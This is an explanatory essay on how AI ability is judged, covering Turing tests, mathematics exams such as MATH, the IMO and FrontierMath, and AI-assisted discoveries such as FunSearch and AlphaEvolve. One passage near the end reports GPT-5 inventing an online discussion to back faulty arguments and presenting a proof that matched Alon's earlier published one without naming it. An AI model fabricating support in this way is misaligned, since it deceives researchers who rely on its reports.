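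Santoro and Monin tested their suspicion in five studies with 5,111 participants. They first asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 human attributes. These people saw only a small gap between humans and AI on ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, but a large gap on the other ten, which included having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love.

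About 800 other people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the attributes that machines seemed to lack as more essential than the other group did. Further experiments tested whether anything humanlike but not human would have the same effect, and whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last experiment, just mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

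The researchers had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that AI shares, but Santoro and Monin wrote for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that participants did not come to see logic or language as less essential. This seriously weakens the experiments as support for Tesler's joke, which is about discounting what machines have done. Participants were also asked about being human rather than being intelligent, and someone can decide that love is essential to humanity without rejecting any test that a machine has passed.

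A later series of three experiments with 920 people, reported in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, did find a downgrade. In the first, 240 people read that robots had become remarkably capable of thinking and acting, or that robots were still in their infancy, or read nothing. They then rated abilities such as planning, communication and thought on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.65 among those who read that robots were capable, 5.20 among those who read that robots were in their infancy, and 5.01 among those who read nothing. The first group was about half a standard deviation below the others. A second experiment with 350 people repeated the result and found no significant change for abilities such as having desires and emotions.

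This is hard to interpret because the scale ran from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans". A person who has just learned that robots plan well may rate planning closer to the robot end because it now seems important for robots, without thinking it any less important for humans.

Other findings are mixed. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) found that after people saw replies from language models, they rated the abilities to act and to feel as less uniquely human. They seem to have been giving up claims to human uniqueness rather than defending them. *Moving the Goal Posts* gives more direct evidence of a change in how people judge actual work. Participants who had first evaluated an AI-made sculpture gave more weight to criteria that apply less to AI when they then rated a human-made one. Comments in art forums and professional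 reviews shifted the same way after the release of ChatGPT, although much else changed in those years.

Together, the experiments make it likely that news about AI shifts people's values somewhat. They can't show whether a particular critic is wrong, because someone with a motive for dropping a test may also have a good reason to drop it.

### The Turing test

Turing's test began as a party game in which a man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. Turing proposed putting a machine in the man's place and asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In most later versions, the interrogator just has to tell a machine from a person.

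Turing also forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that people often mistake this forecast for the criterion. In the best-known recent test, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran 1,023 five-minute games in which a judge talked to a person and a program and chose which was human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a particular persona, judges chose it in 73% of games, more often than they chose the actual people. Without a persona, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds GPT‑4.5 Can Be Mistaken for a Human*, the figure was about 36%. Judges were then right about 64% of the time, which meets Turing's forecast but is well above the 50% expected if they could not tell the program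 from the person.

The persona instructions doubled the model's score without adding to its knowledge of the world. This is evidence that a five-minute test measures social style to a considerable extent.

Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got a very different result by following Turing's description more closely, with no time limit and a game between a man and a woman for comparison. Only one participant misidentified the language model. Participants needed more than five minutes, and Temtsin suggests that shorter limits may explain the earlier passes. However, Temtsin tested the older GPT-4. Jones and Bergen's study, published in *PNAS* in May 2026, also included a 15-minute replication with GPT-5. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) lists GPT-5 among the models that passed a version of the test.

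In September 2026 *Cultural Competence in Context* reported a pass of the Turing test in Finnish, where the researchers had expected imitation to be harder. In 36 completed games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. That meets the criterion the researchers had registered in advance, but with so few games the judges' true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. A far larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), ran 72,191 short tests with 1,916 human judges. The tasks ranged from conversation and word association to describing images and estimating colours. The study found that the gap between people and AI was narrowing.

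Many people had rejected the Turing test long before any program could pass it. In 1995, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave a talk called "The Turing Test Considered Harmful", and Marvin Minsky urged the sponsor of an annual chatbot contest to revoke his "stupid prize". Critics who share their objections today have not changed their criteria. It is harder to defend people who once held that mastering language was the mark of thought against the charge of shifting theirs. Gonçalves asks who, before language models, would have said that learning and using language required no intelligence.

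In 1949, Jefferson had asked for more than language. A machine would have to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, in its extreme form, this view means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. He said the same is true of other people, whom we politely assume to think. Jefferson stated his criterion well in advance, but he named no observation that would show a machine had met it.

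### The ELIZA effect

People also make the opposite mistake and overestimate a program. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. If a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA asked whether her boyfriend had made her come there. Weizenbaum later wrote that very short exposure to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The term "ELIZA effect" now refers to people reading far more understanding into a computer's words than the program warrants.

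Weizenbaum called ELIZA a striking form of Turing's test, and a program called PC Therapist won the first three Loebner Prize contests. Gonçalves objects that Turing had ruled out such programs. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing said it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it developed into a form its makers had intended. On a strict reading, this also raises a doubt about the persona that researchers wrote to help GPT-4.5 pass the test.

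The effect has limits. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. But people's questionnaire answers may differ from their reactions in conversation, and ELIZA's users could respond emotionally even when they knew it was a simple program. The reaction can also affect how people see each other. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, participants attributed humanlike minds to machines that showed social and emotional abilities, and then judged actual people to be less human.

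## Mathematics examinations as a measure, 2021 to 2026

Mathematics exams avoid the main weakness of a five-minute Turing test, because an answer that sounds human can still be marked wrong. From 2021, researchers tested language models largely on questions with known answers. Such questions are easy to mark, and people can forecast the scores, though most of those forecasts were too low.

### The MATH dataset

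*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from American school competitions. In one, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he can choose. He can choose two yellows or one of six pairs of different colours, so the answer is 7. A program grades only the model's final answer, not its working, by comparing it with the stored answer.

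The first models tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. For a rough comparison, a few university students each spent an hour on 20 of the problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two through small arithmetic errors.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, on the existing trend, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) to score 40%. That is more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3, the largest model they tested. They concluded that large gains would need new methods. One obvious method, having the model write out its steps before answering, had lowered the scores.

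Jacob Steinhardt, one of the dataset's authors, then ran a forecasting contest with prize money. In August 2021 the forecasters expected the best score to be 12.7% in June 2022 and 52% in June 2025. The second figure surprised Steinhardt, who wrote that answering half the questions correctly would be pretty impressive and 80% would be super-impressive. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities.

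The best score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%, well outside the range that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. It came from Google's Minerva, which had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. Google trained it further on technical text, had it write out its steps, and took the most common answer from many attempts. So Hendrycks and colleagues were right that size alone would not be enough, but the new methods arrived within about a year. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored about 95%, while the forecasters' trend had pointed to 80% in 2028.

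### The IMO Grand Challenge and its forecasts

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for people under 20. Contestants get six new problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day to solve three of them. They have to write full proofs, and each problem is worth 7 points.

*Team*, a forum thread started by Massot (2019), shows that the IMO Grand Challenge had a website by September 2019. *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge* (Rute, 2021) quotes Daniel Selsam, who helped found the challenge, as hoping to make it the "ImageNet of the 2020s". ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, had shaped much of AI research in the previous decade.

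The goal of the IMO Grand Challenge was an AI that could win a gold medal. Its web page gave a preliminary proposal for the rules. The AI would receive each problem in Lean and return a Lean proof that the kernel could check within ten minutes. It would have the same time as a human contestant, with no other limit on computing power. It would get no partial credit and could not use the internet. Its makers would have to release it as open-source software before the first day of the olympiad, in a form that others could easily rerun.

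Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for their work on AI risk, disagreed about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano estimated an 8% chance that this would happen at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky estimated at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. Metaculus, a forecasting site, had also put the chance of success by 2025 at about 8%, with a median date of 2039.

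Yudkowsky thought the open-source rule was foolish because it could make the forecast false even if the technology existed, and stood by 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and that a silver medal would not change it.

One commenter, who had won a silver medal at the olympiad, warned that winning gold might be much easier for a machine than solving the hardest problem. The 2015 paper had two geometry problems and two kinds of equation that suited specialised software. A program might have scored 35 points on it without coming close to solving problem 6, a problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

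### What the 2024 and 2025 systems met

In July 2024 two systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind had the solutions marked by Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, a two-time olympiad gold medallist. They gave 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold (Google DeepMind, 2024).

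A year later, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Both scored 35 points, the cutoff for gold. The olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, according to Dawn. OpenAI had former medallists mark its model's proofs.

| Rule | Google DeepMind's systems, 2024 | Gemini and OpenAI's model, 2025 |
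|---|---|---|
| Problems and proofs in Lean | Mostly: people translated the problems, and the geometry solution used another formal language | No: both models read and wrote ordinary language |
| No partial credit | Yes: four complete solutions | Yes: five complete solutions |
| Human time limits | No: some problems took up to three days | Yes |
| No internet | No sign of a breach | Yes for OpenAI's model, by OpenAI's account |
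| Open source before the first day | No | No |
| Gold-medal score | No: 28 points | Yes: 35 points |

Neither year's systems met the challenge as written, and people on the challenge's forum pointed this out in July 2025. Harmonic did better on the first rule. Its *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* reports formally verified proofs that needed no human marking. But Harmonic published the proofs after the contest and had not released the system beforehand.

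The lack of Lean proofs matters less than the lack of open-source code. The challenge required Lean proofs to remove ambiguity about scoring, and official olympiad graders also remove most of it. Its organisers had also never settled how to write "find all functions with this property" in Lean without giving away the answer. A rival contest, the AIMO Prize, required models to read the same text as human contestants and write solutions that experts could mark. The open-source rule is harder to set aside, because outsiders could not rerun either 2025 model. Anyone who had asked for a reproducible system could fairly say they had not received one, but that complaint is more about evidence and access than about mathematical ability.

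In a comment on Manifold's betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that the 8% referred to the Grand Challenge's definition. That gave him technical grounds to object, but the market resolved to yes and he confirmed it.

The 4% forecast held up better. Under Christiano's rule, problem 6 counted as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases problem 3 counted instead. The second exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest. Only 6 of the 630 contestants got full marks on it, and both models failed to solve it. The commenter's warning about 35 points came true, though with general language models rather than specialised software.

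AI systems achieved perfect scores in July 2026, after the forecast dates had passed. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each reported 42 out of 42, and Xiaohongshu said its result came from the olympiad's official judging. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports seven perfect scores among the 666 human contestants.

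### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with unpublished problems written by mathematicians. The best models solved under 2% of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. A model can run Python code while it works. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and gets one point if the answer is correct and zero otherwise.

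FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student. Epoch later added Tier 4, which contains research-level problems. The best Tier 4 score on the day it was announced was 6.25%, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13%, GPT-5.2 Pro 31% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%.

In spring 2026, bettors in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* considered 60–70% the most likely year-end score and gave a score of 90% or more a 4% chance. In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), models had by then solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch called the tier saturated.

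Part of that jump came from repairs to the test. In June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. A model gets no credit for solving a problem correctly if the stored answer is wrong, so the earlier scores probably understate what models could do. The repairs don't explain the whole jump, since Claude Opus 5 scored only 73.2% on the corrected Tier 4.

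The errors also cast doubt on an earlier estimate by Epoch AI that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. In Epoch's 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 29% of the problems on a single try and 46% at least once. Each doubling of the number of tries added less than the one before. Faulty problems may explain part of what looked like a limit on the model.

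### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from many academic subjects, with more in mathematics than in any other. When Long Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. They thought it plausible that models would score above 50% by the end of that year.

In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with tools. In September, OpenAI listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% with tools.

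Humanity's Last Exam is a poor guide to mathematical ability specifically. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Tier 4 of FrontierMath (97.6% to 87.8%) but lower on Humanity's Last Exam (57.2% to 65.0%).

### Reasons for retiring a test

Saturation is the simplest reason to replace a test. Tier 4 scores are based on 41 problems, so one lucky or unlucky answer changes a score by 2.4 points, and the test can no longer rank models that all score close to 100%. MATH, with scores at 95%, and an olympiad on which several models get full marks can't reliably rank the top models either. Replacing these tests is justified, though models reached the MATH score that Steinhardt had said in advance would be super-impressive. Humanity's Last Exam could still distinguish between models in September 2026, when top scores were about 65%.

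Contamination is a more serious objection because it affects what the old scores measured. MATH's problems come from public contests whose solutions are on the web, so a model may have seen many of them in training. That is a good reason to distrust a MATH score taken alone, but models can also be tested on the new problems the olympiad sets every July, so contamination is a weak reason to deny that they can do competition mathematics.

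FrontierMath's problems are private, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. If this access had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI held back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the other 20. The difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison gives no evidence that the access helped.

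Published research can also make a private question easier. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. When testing models on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the questions and has a model check transcripts for copied answers, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of notes on the testing.

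Short-answer scoring has a different fault, because a correct guess can earn full marks. For example, someone who is asked for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers can notice that 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 equal 1, 4 and 9, and guess 100² without proving it. Google DeepMind researchers found in 2025 that the best model from outside Google trailed theirs by only 6.9 points on olympiad-style short answers. On a harder set that required proofs, the best outside model scored 23.3% and theirs scored 65.7%. This justifies adding tests of proof to MATH and FrontierMath. The objection doesn't apply to the olympiad results, because graders awarded those marks for complete proofs.

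### The objection that exams are not research

Every exam question has a known answer, and a talented teenager can solve an olympiad problem in a few hours. A researcher has to choose the problem, often without knowing whether the statement is true or whether any existing method can settle it.

People made this objection while scores were still low. Christiano wrote in 2022 that the olympiad bet "doesn't bear that much on deep facts about intelligence", though he expected to learn a good deal about timing from a gold medal. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score was then 8%, would not by itself show an ability to do research autonomously. Before the 2025 olympiad, Epoch AI warned that an easy set of problems could let AlphaProof win gold and make headlines without showing much that was new. Critics who repeat the objection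 now are using a criterion that predates the high scores, but it does not defend earlier predictions that models would fail the exams.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gave models 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Bloom had picked the problems partly for their difficulty, so the gap between this score and the 97.6% on Tier 4 reflects harder questions as well as the difference between an exam and research.

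## First new results and mistaken claims, 2023 to 2025

Language models contributed to new mathematics before they did well in these exams. In December 2023, Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which used a language model to find a mathematical object larger than any known one of its kind. No AI system reached a silver-medal score at the olympiad until seven months later. Most of the model's suggestions to FunSearch were useless, but this did little harm because a separate program tested each one.

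### Cap sets

A cap set is a collection of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, that contains no line. Three different strings form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. For example, 00, 11 and 22 form a line, and so do 10, 11 and 12. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n.

There are nine strings for n = 2. We can go through them in numerical order and keep each string unless it completes a line with two already kept. We keep 00 and 01, but drop 02 because it completes a line with them. We keep 10 and 11, then drop 12 because it is on a line with those two. We also drop the last three, because 20 is on a line with 00 and 10, 21 with 01 and 11, and 22 with 00 and 11. The four strings left, 00, 01, 10 and 11, form a cap set, and no cap set for n = 2 is larger.

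For longer strings, the same procedure keeps exactly those made of 0s and 1s. It gives 8 strings for n = 3, where the largest cap set has 9, and 256 for n = 8, where mathematicians had already found a cap set of 496. Taking the strings in a different order can produce a larger cap set, so one approach is to look for a good order.

### How FunSearch searched

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how FunSearch did this. A person wrote the procedure above as a program, together with an evaluator that counts the strings in the resulting cap set. The missing part was a priority function, a short piece of code that gives each string a number. The procedure then considers the strings with the highest numbers first. The search began with a function that gave every string the same priority, and repeated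 four steps:

1. The system picks two priority functions from its store, favouring those that have built large cap sets. It puts them in a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the empty heading of a third function.
2. The language model writes the third function.
3. The evaluator runs the new function and counts the strings in the cap set it builds. The system throws away any function that crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid result.
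4. The system stores the working functions with their scores, so that they can appear in later prompts.

A search like this can get stuck when every small change to the current best function makes it worse. FunSearch therefore ran several separate populations of functions. Every four hours it cleared the worse half of the populations and restarted each one with a high-scoring function from a surviving population.

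For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings in only 4 of 140 runs, and the results in the paper took about a million samples from the model. Anyone with a computer can check the answer quickly, because each pair of strings determines the one string that would complete a line, and there are only 130,816 pairs.

FunSearch's new cap set beat the old record of 496, a criterion set before the result. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argued that a result better than any known one can't have come straight from the training data. Google DeepMind (2023) described FunSearch's results as the first discoveries in open mathematical problems made using language models.

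### What the language model contributed

Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations for a genetic algorithm*, objected that the model had shown very little understanding of mathematics. It was repeatedly given two functions and wrote a third, without being told that it was working on cap sets. Davis pointed out that a superhuman mathematician in the model's place would have had no chance to use their abilities.

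This is a fair description of the system, but the model made it much faster. On a related problem, the developers replaced the model with hand-written rules for changing the code. That version needed more than a million attempts to get within 800 points of the best possible score. FunSearch's best run started 1,161 points short, was 468 short after 840 calls to the model, and reached the best possible score after about 1.7 million calls. So the model was good at suggesting changes to code that were worth trying, which is useful but not the same as knowing mathematics.

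People also did some of the mathematics. For large n, the size of the largest cap set is roughly γⁿ for some number γ, and earlier work had shown that γ is between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2184. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, then read the code it had written and noticed a previously unknown symmetry. The team restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. Davis found this exchange the most interesting part of the project and gave Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for it.

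FunSearch had little autonomy, because people chose the problem, wrote the procedure and the evaluator, and redirected the search halfway through. Anyone making a claim about such a system has to specify who did these things.

### Why the method suits constructions

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch worked best when a program could evaluate answers quickly, when the score showed how much better one answer was than another, and when people could isolate the part of the code to improve. They said that proving theorems was outside its scope because it was unclear how to score a proof informatively enough. A function that builds a cap set of size 480 is better than one that builds a cap set of size 450, and a few more changes may bring it to 500. But Lean rejects a proof with one small gap just as it rejects nonsense, so a search gets little indication that it is getting closer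 to a valid proof.

A construction also gives only a lower limit. The four strings found above prove that the largest cap set for n = 2 has at least four members. To prove that it has no more than four, we have to rule out all 126 collections of five strings. A computer can do that easily, but as n grows, the number of collections soon becomes too large to check, and mathematicians need a general argument. The upper limit of 2.756 came from such an argument, published by Ellenberg and Gijswijt in 2017, and FunSearch did not lower it.

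### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented AlphaEvolve, a more powerful successor to FunSearch. It used Google's Gemini models and could rewrite files of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch had changed a function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve also needed thousands of samples rather than millions.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result was about multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen reduced this to 49 in 1969. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which can involve the square root of −1. The saving can add up because programs can apply the method repeatedly to blocks of a much larger matrix.

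Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted that the saving had much practical value, because the method uses complex numbers even when the matrices are real. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the method could need anywhere from 50 to 144 real multiplications for real matrices. A catalogue at the University of Lille now lists a variant that also takes 48 multiplications but avoids complex coefficients, which removes this objection. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* poses 47 as the next target, but warns that somebody might reach it with more computing power and no new mathematical insight.

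Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In one improvement, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The previous record was 592, and the proven upper limit was 868.

After FunSearch, Davis had asked whether the approach would work beyond its first four problems, and now accepted that it did. But Davis complained that Google DeepMind had published the statements of only the 13 problems with improved answers. It also hadn't reported how much human time and computing each attempt took.

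In November, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and two colleagues, including Terence Tao, partly addressed this complaint in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reported AlphaEvolve's failures as well as its successes on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve improved the best known solution on 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. That is a success rate of 34% if only improvements count, but some of the solutions it matched may already be the best possible.

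The improvements were small. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert could perhaps have found any one of them in a few months, but that the team, which was not expert in many of the fields, had needed only a day or two for each. On one problem, a cheap model beat the published bound for a few dollars. That bound may have survived because few people had tried hard to beat it. To judge how impressive it is to break a human record, we therefore need to know how much effort went into setting it.

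The amount of work the users did is less clear. Georgiev and colleagues reported that setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the first covers preparing a single problem, while the second includes learning from failed attempts what the problem should have been.

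AlphaEvolve could also work towards general results. In one mode, it had to write a program that worked for every size of a problem, and the program was scored on many sizes. It found a general construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction. Another Google system, Deep Think, supplied the proof that the construction worked, and AlphaProof formalized that proof in Lean.

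Sometimes people found more in the output than they had asked for. In October 2025 Ellenberg and four other mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for pairs of card shufflings with a large value of a quantity called the d-invariant. It wrote a program of about 50 lines. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. The group then recognised that it was building cubes in many dimensions, which nobody had told AlphaEvolve to look for.

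### GPT-5 and a bound in convex optimisation

A chatbot can attempt any question, but if the question has no score, somebody has to check the answer. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI ran on 20 August 2025.

It concerned gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The length of each step is the slope multiplied by a fixed step size. For the function x²/2, the slope at x is x. Starting at 4 with a step size of 0.5, we move to 2 and then to 1. The values of the function at these points are 8, 2 and 0.5, so it drops by 6 and then by 1.5.

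In *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025) asked when the drops never get bigger from one step to the next. If the drops can grow, progress may almost stop before a sudden fall, so it is hard to know when to end the search. For smooth, bowl-shaped functions, the answer depends on L, a number that limits how fast the slope can change. In the example above, L is 1.

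The first version of their paper proved that the drops never grow if the step size is at most 1/L and can grow if it is above 1.75/L, but left the range in between open. Bubeck gave this version to GPT-5 Pro and asked it to improve the 1/L bound. It returned a proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L after about 17 minutes.

| Source of the proof | Largest step size covered |
|---|---|
| Barzilai and colleagues, first version | 1/L |
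| GPT-5 Pro, August 2025 | 1.5/L |
| Barzilai and colleagues, second version | 1.75/L |

GPT-5's proof shows that each drop exceeds the next by at least (1.5/L − step size) × (change in slope)². This amount can't be negative if the step size is at most 1.5/L. In the example, the slope changes from 4 to 2, so the formula gives a minimum difference of (1.5 − 0.5) × 2² = 4, and the actual difference is 6 − 1.5 = 4.5.

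Bubeck checked the proof and found it correct. However, GPT-5's theorem was weaker than the result in the second version of the human paper, which was already public and had closed the whole gap. *Convexity of Optimization Curves* (Le, 2025) also gives 1.75/L as the exact limit. Bubeck and colleagues classify the experiment as rediscovery.

The result is still some evidence of ability. Bubeck found no sign of a web search in the model's reasoning, and the model's proof was quite different from the one in the paper's second version. Bubeck had not tried any other papers first, so the success was not picked from many failures. But Bubeck knew in advance that the theorem could be improved and gave the model a proof to build on. Bubeck estimated that the same improvement would have taken some experts hours and most a few days. Bubeck and colleagues add that OpenAI's internal models, given a few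 hours, reached 1.75/L without seeing the paper's first version.

### The Erdős claim of October 2025

Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems Paul Erdős posed and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Bubeck posted that GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), Mark Sellke, also of OpenAI, then reported solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, presented these results as GPT-5 having found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had "all been open for decades".

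Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joked that OpenAI's staff had been "hoisted by their own GPTards". *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Weil's post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

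Bubeck later said that the word "solved" had been tongue-in-cheek and that the excitement was about searching the literature. In *Erdosgate*, Marcus did not believe this account of the later posts, and compared the episode to OpenAI's misleading claim in 2019 that a robot had "solved" the Rubik's cube. Bubeck's first post did say plainly that the solution was old, but that information was missing by the time Weil repeated the story.

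The searches themselves were impressive. Problem 1043 asks whether a certain region of the plane always casts a shadow of length 2 or less in some direction. Christian Pommerenke had answered it in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, which relied on an earlier paper in German. Even the standard published review omitted it. The paper that settles problem 515 does not mention Erdős or the problem, and uses different terms. For a partial result on problem 750, GPT-5 found a theorem on a slightly different question and added the short argument that connected the two.

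The episode also led Bloom, Tao and others to start recording on the site when GPT-5 and other models had searched the literature for a solution to a problem and found none. A failed search does not prove that no solution exists, but these records made later claims about Erdős problems easier to judge.

In the Erdős case, GPT-5 had named its sources and people misdescribed its work. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan described a more worrying case. They asked GPT-5 for the smallest number of checks that an error-correcting code needs in order to avoid certain patterns built from networks of n points. It first answered that the number was about n, gave several faulty arguments and made up an online discussion to support them. When challenged, it produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. The researchers then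 found a construction that needed no more than that, which seemed to settle the question.

They soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his. When somebody asked GPT-5 Pro the question in a new conversation, it named Alon's paper. A proof checker would not have caught this, because the proof was correct. A claim that a result is new needs a literature search that does not rely on the conversation that produced the proof.

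### The training-data objection

Such cases seemed to support the view, common at the time, that language models could only recombine what people had already written. This view had several versions, and the evidence affects each differently.

In *Dwarkesh's Question* (Marginal Revolution, February 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks why models that have memorised most human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that two facts from different fields suggest a cure. The post recalls its author's 2023 joke that models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked for them, but describes this as less clear by 2025.

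In March 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote that AI was only filling in the gaps between known facts, according to Slashdot. In a podcast from the same month, summarised by Kim (2025) in *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?*, LeCun explained why models had been unable to invent new things. He expected AI to solve new problems eventually, but not with the language models of the time. In June, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) found no example of a model reaching a new concept comparable to August Kekulé's idea that benzene is a ring.

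FunSearch had already disproved the strictest version, that a system built on a language model can't produce anything new, by finding a cap set of size 512 when no one had known of one that size. This result doesn't meet Patel's request for a connection between known facts, because FunSearch made a long series of small changes and kept the best. It also doesn't show what a model can do without an evaluator.

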